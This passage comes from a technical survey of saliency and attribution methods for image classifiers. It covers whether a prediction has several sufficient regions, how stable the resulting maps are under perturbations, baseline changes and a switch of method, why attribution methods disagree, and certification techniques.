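Their program divides the image into 16 superpixels and removes the one that affects the class score least. It then divides the remaining pixels again and repeats the process until the next removal would change the label. The pixels left at that point form the first view. The program then removes this view from the full image and, if the label stays the same, searches the rest for another. It stops when the leftover pixels no longer produce the label.

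A ResNet-101 had six views for a photograph of an Egyptian cat, showing details such as an eye with the stripes of the face, an ear, and the stripes of the body. With all six masked, the network labelled the picture "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly. Of five attribution methods applied to the original prediction, some marked the eyes and others the nose or the ears. Kawano and colleagues suggest that the methods disagreed because the prediction had several sources of support. That is plausible, but the methods also define importance differently, so they would sometimes disagree even about a prediction with only one source.

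Predictions with more views were more often correct. The table shows the results for ResNet-101 on the ImageNet validation images.

| Number of views | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.8% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 90.5% | 93.7% |

The pattern also holds across networks. Kawano and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between a network's average number of views and its accuracy. Average confidence correlated less strongly with accuracy. A developer could therefore compare models on unlabelled photographs by counting views.

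Having several views doesn't necessarily cause a prediction to be correct, because a clear, typical photograph probably offers more views and is also easier to classify. Among images the network labelled "pizza", those with more than five views showed familiar pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings, while some with one view weren't pizzas. A better network may also handle masked images better, which would raise its count of views even if it used no more evidence in the original photograph.

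### A score that allows for several right answers

Deletion tests can reject a sufficient region because another one keeps the output high. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, proposed a score intended to avoid this, called Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI). A threshold first divides the saliency map into a highlighted area and the rest. The score is then

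$$\mathrm{MSI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(S_{\text{in}} - S_{\text{out}}) + (\bar{S} - \bar{H})\Big] - a$$

$S_{\text{in}}$ is the classifier's accuracy when only the highlighted area is visible, and $S_{\text{out}}$ is its accuracy when only the rest is visible. $\bar{S}$ is the average accuracy as the program reveals the highlighted area in order of score, and $\bar{H}$ is the average as it deletes that area in the same order. The program masks everything outside the highlighted area before the deletion starts, so no other region can support the prediction. The last term, $a$, is the highlighted share of the image and penalises large areas.

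The formula can be applied to the earlier picture of two birds, each filling a tenth of the image, with a classifier that is right whenever at least one bird is visible. The map gives the highlighted area a score of 1 and everything else 0.

| Highlighted area | $S_{\text{in}} - S_{\text{out}}$ | $\bar{S} - \bar{H}$ | $a$ | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bird | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Both birds | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
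| Sky, as large as one bird | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| The whole picture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Deleting one bird or the piece of sky from the full picture leaves the label unchanged, so an ordinary deletion test can't distinguish them. MSI clearly distinguishes them, but highlighting one bird gets half the score of highlighting both, because the second bird remains outside the highlighted area and raises $S_{\text{out}}$. A map of a single correct region therefore scores lower than a compact map of all the evidence.

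Singh and colleagues also trained a module, LAX, to produce maps that do well on this kind of measure. On CIFAR-10, LAX had an MSI of 0.007 and Grad-CAM −0.225. LAX led only because MSI subtracts a penalty for area. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher before the penalty, at 0.374 to 0.345, but its maps highlighted 60% of the image, compared with 34% for LAX. LAX did better at insertion and Grad-CAM at deletion, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the images contain several informative regions.

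Those areas depend on the threshold, which was 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for the other datasets. Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that gives the highest MSI for a given model and dataset. A fair comparison would use a threshold chosen separately for each attribution method, since one that suits one method's range of scores may make another's highlighted area too large.

### What people learn from several regions

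Shitole and colleagues tested whether people understand a classifier better when they see several regions. They recruited 60 engineering students, aged 18 to 30, at their own university. Each student saw ten ImageNet photographs and was assigned to one of three groups, which received structured attention graphs, Grad-CAM maps or I-GOS maps. For each photograph, the student predicted which of two partly hidden versions would be more likely to get the original label from the classifier.

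Students who saw the graph got 8.6 of the ten questions right on average. Those who saw an I-GOS map got 5.4 and those who saw a Grad-CAM map got 5.3, while guessing would give 5. Students who saw the graph were also more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Students who saw a heatmap were about equally confident in both, so they couldn't tell when they had understood the classifier.

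The difference is large, but the questions favoured the graph. A graph shows the classifier's measured confidence for partly hidden versions of the photograph, and the students had to predict how the classifier would behave on other partly hidden versions. They could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. A heatmap contains no information about combinations of patches.

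A follow-up with 40 more students tested what contributed to the result. One group saw the graph without the click feature, and another had the click feature but saw only the regions at the top of the graph. Both scored significantly lower than students with the complete version, though the group without the click feature still did significantly better than the heatmap groups. A list of regions therefore seems more useful when people can also see how the confidence changes as patches disappear.

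The study doesn't show whether graphs help people find a faulty model or decide when to overrule one. It also used only ten photographs and students from one university, so its results may not apply to doctors or people appealing against a moderation decision.

The graphs took longer to read than the heatmaps. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* lists this among the graphs' main drawbacks, and adds that each graph explains only one image. It instead translates the sufficient regions of many images into named parts, such as a bird's head, wing and beak, and looks for a short list of combinations that covers as many images of a class as possible. This list is quicker to read, but it describes the class in general and can't replace the regions of a disputed photograph. The same combination may also hold for several classes.

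### When one region is enough

A single region is faster to compute and easier to use than a full list. In Shitole and colleagues' timings, a Grad-CAM map took about 4 seconds per image, while a graph from the widest search took about 38 seconds. The full list is also unnecessary for many purposes. In the earlier example, where a ruler is enough for the model to predict cancer, the developers have found a problem regardless of how many other regions would also be enough.

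One region can be enough to suggest a fault, but finding a sensible one doesn't rule out a fault, because the other regions may not be sensible. Someone who saw one of the three tennis regions, chosen at random, would miss the shorts two times out of three.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* has another defence, which is that it doesn't claim the top-ranked region is the only relevant one. It proposes using the region's size as an additional check on a prediction. Regions were larger for misclassified images, but only by an average of 2.6% of the image area, while typical sizes ranged from 5% for some models to 25% for others. The paper accepts that this check may have limited practical value. The presence of a second region looks like a more useful signal, since ResNet-101 was right for 54% of images with one region and 81% of those with two.

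An analyst can often detect a second region without a new search. Kawano and colleagues' program masks each view it finds and runs the classifier once more. If the label stays the same, the rest of the image is also sufficient, so it contains at least one other minimal region. If the label changes, there may still be other sufficient regions. They may overlap the first or, if the classifier is non-monotonic, be separate from it but sufficient only when more of the image is hidden.

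## Whether the answer survives small changes and a change of method

The last premise behind reporting a single region is that the answer doesn't depend on arbitrary choices. This premise can fail if the region moves when the image changes slightly but the prediction doesn't, when an analyst changes a setting such as the baseline or the random seed, or when the analyst switches to another attribution method. If several regions of an image could support its label, a small shift in the scores may change which one a method reports.

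### Changes to the image that nobody can see

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, made invisible changes to 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They compared the saliency maps before and after the changes, using the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the output back through the network relative to a reference image. The changes never altered the label the network gave a photograph.

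The mildest version moved every pixel value up or down at random by 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. For every method tested, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This is still well above chance, since two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels.

They also searched for changes that would distort the saliency maps most. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they outlined a cloud above the truck as a SLIC superpixel and looked for a change that would concentrate the scores on it. All three methods then highlighted the cloud, and the label was still "trailer truck". Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate.

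A gradient map can change this much because it depends on the slope of the output, which can change while the output stays the same. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the map never changes. Now suppose the score is the sum of two curved functions, one responding to a bird's head and the other to its wing. The gradient map is a mixture of a head pattern and a wing pattern, weighted by the two slopes. A change to the image that makes one function steeper and the other flatter can put the wing first, even if the total score is the same.

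Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up over many pixels. If a pattern spreads evenly over 10,000 pixel values, changing each value in the most harmful direction has about 100 times the effect of changing each one by the same amount in a random direction.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the maps may be correct for both images, because each describes the network's sensitivity at its own image. The network would then be fragile, rather than the method. Even so, a correct map doesn't justify saying that the model relied on the truck, because that claim is presumably meant to hold for any photograph that looks the same.

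The problem persists in newer networks. Nishankar and colleagues found that the same method's sensitivity differs greatly between networks, and *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability depends on both the model and the method, not just the model.

### Changes to the settings

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks that behave identically but store their images differently. The first reads handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, they added a constant $m$ to every image and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it:

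$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{T}m$$

With $m = -1$, pixel values run from −1 to 0. Both networks have the same weights, predictions and accuracy (98.3%), so a map that describes the model's behaviour should be the same for both. In a second experiment, $m$ was a checkerboard pattern.

| | Shift of −1 | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | same map | same map |
| Gradient times pixel value | different | different |
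| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | different | different |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of the lowest pixel value | same map | different |

Zero represents black in the first network's input and white in the second's, so a baseline of zeros compares the digit with a black image in one case and a white image in the other. The checkerboard shift adds its pattern to the digits but not to the uniform baseline, so the pattern appears in the map. SmoothGrad doesn't help, because it averages maps that share the same fault. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift from a drawing of a cat to make gradient times pixel value produce a misleading map of their choice.

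Shifting the baseline together with the images fixes the problem for Integrated Gradients. The differences from the baseline and the gradients along the path stay the same, so the map does too. The fault is therefore in the rule for choosing the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* accordingly counts dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the resulting map as the only correct one. That is reasonable for technical readers, but the owner of a flagged photograph who receives only a highlighted region can't check the baseline.

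The replacement value also matters. In the study of forged photographs, the measured advantage of the region map changed sign with a different replacement value, though chance could explain the change. Segmentation matters too, because MOXIE's alternatives changed when the images were divided differently.

A change of random seed is easier to reason about than a change of baseline because it doesn't alter the question, so any reversal in the ranking of regions is error. Suppose RISE uses 6,000 masks, each of which keeps a given pixel with a probability of 0.1. The pixel's score is then an average over about 600 outputs. If those outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the score has a standard error of about 0.008, so one region's lead of 0.01 over another could easily reverse with another seed. An analyst can repeat the calculation with several seeds and report how often the same region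 comes first.

### Different methods, different regions

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most cared about which features ranked highest, and 24 thought the scores themselves could not be compared across methods.

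The researchers therefore measured overlap between the top features. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked features from two methods, their feature agreement is

$$\frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

On a ResNet-18, with photographs divided along the outlines of objects, LIME and KernelSHAP, a Shapley method, had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

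In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

#### The reply that the methods answer different questions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that most reported disagreements between methods reveal nothing about the model because the methods compute different quantities. It proposes that the analyst first confirm that both methods explain the same output, such as the logit for "sheep", and score the same units, such as pixels or superpixels. The analyst then compares the baselines and what each method treats as an absent feature, and finally runs each method with a larger computing budget to measure its approximation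 error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement.

The results for the model of reoffending support this reply. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity, while the second also multiplies by the size of the input or its distance from a baseline. Because the disagreement follows this division so closely, it is unlikely to be just noise.

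But the procedure will almost never find a real disagreement. According to the same paper, five choices determine an attribution: what absence means, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered inputs and the rule for passing scores back through the network. Two methods that match on all five should produce the same map, apart from approximation error. The reply therefore explains the disagreement as a difference between the questions being asked, and the user still has to choose which question to ask.

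In the earlier bird picture, Shapley values rank the head highest, while hiding one patch at a time gives every patch a score of zero. Both results are correct, so a user can choose between them only by deciding what the report is for. An owner who disputes a forgery verdict may want to know whether the verdict would stand without the highlighted area. A developer who suspects a shortcut may want to know whether a ruler alone is enough to make the classifier answer "cancer". Running the classifier on an altered image can answer both questions, whichever method was used to find the region.

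### What the scores cannot settle

Two methods can also agree and both be uninformative. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, introduced earlier, shows this for complete and linear methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A user wants to know which of two descriptions fits the model near the image, for example whether the output rises or falls as a pixel gets brighter. The user has to decide from the scores alone. Let $p$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that fit the first description, and $q$ the lowest over all models that fit the second. Then

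$$p + q \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves $p = q = 1/2$.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its actual value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include functions that fit either description near the image and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and for them the scores do reveal how the output responds.

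A one-pixel image illustrates the proof. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is black. Two models both output 0 for black and 0.5 for a brightness of 0.8, but near 0.8 the first model's output rises with brightness and the second's falls. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the total change in output from the baseline, so the pixel scores 0.5 in both models. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels, because a pixel that a model uses independently of the others must get the same score as in the one-pixel case.

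Failures also occur in models that weren't specially constructed. Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, and for a suitable range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score was wrong for a quarter to a half of the models. In their image experiments, on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, all the methods performed close to chance, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. Those experiments tested single pixels, so they don't measure how well scores for whole regions would perform.

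#### Which region claims the theorem affects

The theorem extends to groups of features, so the earlier warnings about positive and zero scores also apply when an analyst adds up Integrated Gradients scores over a segment. The theorem does not affect the claim that a segment has the largest share of the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a black image, which is true by definition if the calculation is right.

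When the range extends as far as the baseline, the assumptions exclude the question of what would happen if the baseline completely replaced the region. The scores don't determine the answer either, because the two bird classifiers compared earlier have the same Shapley values but respond differently when the head is removed.

Direct tests of sufficiency or necessity are unaffected, since they don't infer the model's behaviour from scores. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the cost of such testing. If the output changes by at most $L$ times any change in a feature, then $n$ random queries within a range $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

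$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For a 1% effect, a 5% range and $L = 1$, five queries give a 92% probability for one pixel. For ten pixels together, the paper estimates that exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 queries, because the search has to cover combinations of values. A report about one region and one stated replacement needs only one query.

#### Rankings that should survive retraining

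*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, complete and stable across models. Here, unlike earlier, "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features. A computer has checked the proof, which assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different features.

The earlier images made of two identical halves show why a faithful ranking may not be stable across classifiers. If one classifier uses the left half and another the right, a faithful ranking must put the left half first for one and the right half first for the other. A ranking that is the same for both must either be wrong about one of them or rank the halves equally. This limits any report that is supposed to remain valid after the developers retrain the classifier, though a ranking can still be faithful for one fixed classifier.

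*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studied networks that model people's judgements of whether images are authentic. Grad-CAM maps from different architectures agreed only moderately, and much less than maps from variants of the same architecture.

### Certificates for pixels

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that part of a map won't move under small changes to the image. It computes maps for many noisy copies of the image and keeps only what most of them share. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses this idea to bound how much a map as a whole can change. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify individual pixels, which is more useful for reporting a location.

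Their program adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$ to 100 copies of the image and marks the top $K$% of pixels in each map. It certifies a pixel as important if it can establish, with 99.9% confidence, that the pixel would be in the top group for more than a share $\tau = 0.75$ of all such noisy copies. It certifies unimportant pixels in the same way and abstains on the rest. The result then holds for every change to the image up to a distance of

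$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers a change of 0.10 in one value, or of about 0.00026 in each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image. The random changes that Ghorbani and colleagues made amount to a distance of about 12, roughly 120 times the guaranteed distance, so the guarantee doesn't cover the attack that moved the highlight to the cloud.

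Guaranteeing the result over a larger distance needs more noise or a stricter threshold. With $\tau = 0.95$ the distance would be about 0.25, but Anani and colleagues could then certify no pixels because they used only 100 copies. Even if a pixel stayed in the top group in all 100 maps, the program could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that its true share was at least $0.001^{1/100} \approx 0.93$, which is below the threshold.

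The method also takes 100 times as much computation per map. RISE used 6,000 masks per map, so certifying one image would take about 600,000 runs of the classifier. The guarantee applies to the smoothed result, not to the original map.

On 100 ImageNet photographs, RISE had the most certified pixels when the researchers computed the maps for the input pixels, followed by LRP. Almost no pixels were certified for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation on ResNet-18. When the program abstains on a pixel, it can offer no guarantee for that pixel. This doesn't prove that an invisible change would alter the pixel's result, because the noise used for certification is much stronger than the changes it protects against.

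A high share of certified pixels can also be misleading. With $K = 5$, the program could certify most of a map's pixels as unimportant. In the last layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation were the most stable methods because their maps were nearly constant grids. Both methods did no better than chance at finding the right photograph in a grid of four. Deleting the pixels they ranked highest still made the classifier's confidence fall sharply, which Anani and colleagues attribute to the grid pattern damaging the image.

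### Certificates for a region's label

When a report names a single region, it may matter more whether that region still produces the label when a little more of the image is visible. In an example from *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), LIME selected patches that were enough for a vision transformer to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but the label changed to "coral reef" when three more patches were visible.

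They define the stability rate of a region as the share of cases in which its label stays the same when up to $r$ randomly chosen patches are added. To estimate this rate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a program needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random additions. An accuracy of 10 percentage points with 90% confidence takes 150 runs of the classifier, and 5 points with 99% confidence takes 1,060. The number doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network.

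An earlier paper, *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), gives a method for guaranteeing that adding up to a certain number of patches won't change the label. The method replaces the classifier with one that averages the original's predictions over copies of the image in which each patch stays visible with probability $\lambda$. Jin and colleagues show that the guarantee can't extend beyond $1/(2\lambda)$ added patches. With $\lambda = 0.25$, that is two patches, and the averaged classifier is substantially less accurate than the original. The 2023 paper describes the loss of accuracy as small.

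Sampling works with the original classifier and gives useful results even for 100 added patches, but its guarantee is weaker. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a region consisted of 49 of an image's 196 patches. There are 529,544 ways to add up to three of the other patches. If 459 random additions all keep the label, we can be 99% confident that at most 1% of the possible additions would change it. Up to about 5,300 additions could therefore still change the label, and an adversary could use any one of them.

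For the vision models, regions from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those from gradient methods, and all of them had higher rates than random regions. The rate compares the classifier's label for the enlarged region with its label for the region alone, not with its label for the full image. A region labeled "coral reef" in a picture of a turtle could therefore be perfectly stable, so an analyst has to check first that the region gets the same label as the full image.

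### Whether pooling makes the answer steadier

Averaging scores over a segment should reduce random noise. In Ghorbani and colleagues' results, random changes to the image disturbed small patches of the map but left its overall shape much the same. Averaging the map over segments would probably have kept the same top region in many of those cases.

Averaging doesn't cancel the errors caused by deliberate changes, because those changes push many scores in the same direction. The attack on the truck photograph raised the scores of a whole superpixel, so pooling over the same superpixels could have made the cloud the reported region. Noise in the image can also move the segment boundaries.

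Krishna and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 for segments and 0.001 for pixels, but the difference may not be due to pooling, because the two figures come from different pairs of methods. The segment figure is for LIME and KernelSHAP, which both fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs for partly hidden images, while the pixel figure is for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure different things. The image outlines they used also tend to produce few segments, which makes agreement by chance more likely. If an image has five segments and $k$ is 4, two random rankings have an average feature agreement of 0.8.

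Coarser maps agree more often even when they contain no information. Two maps of pure noise have the same highest-scoring pixel about one time in 50,000 for a 224 × 224 image, the same highest-scoring segment one time in 48 if there are 48 equal segments, and the same highest-scoring quarter of the image one time in four. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* similarly suggests that Grad-CAM's maps may look more consistent than LIME's because they have low resolution and spread similar scores over large areas.

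*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a better argument for regions. It proves that separate scores for features can't represent some very simple functions of one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups can. Suppose a classifier needs both a bird's wing and its tail, so hiding either one, or both, lowers the output from 1 to 0. Separate scores can't fit all three results, because the wing and the tail would each need a score of 1, and the two scores would also have to add up to 1. A single score of 1 for the pair fits the drop when both are hidden.

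XRAI and SWAG don't directly measure the effect of a whole segment, so any errors in how the pixel scores account for combinations of pixels carry over to their results. Hiding or revealing the whole segment does measure that effect, provided the segment contains the right parts.

To test whether pooling a saliency map over image segments makes its top region more stable, an analyst could hold the method, the images and the small changes fixed, and count how often the top region stays the same with and without pooling. The pooled maps should then do better than random maps averaged over the same segments.
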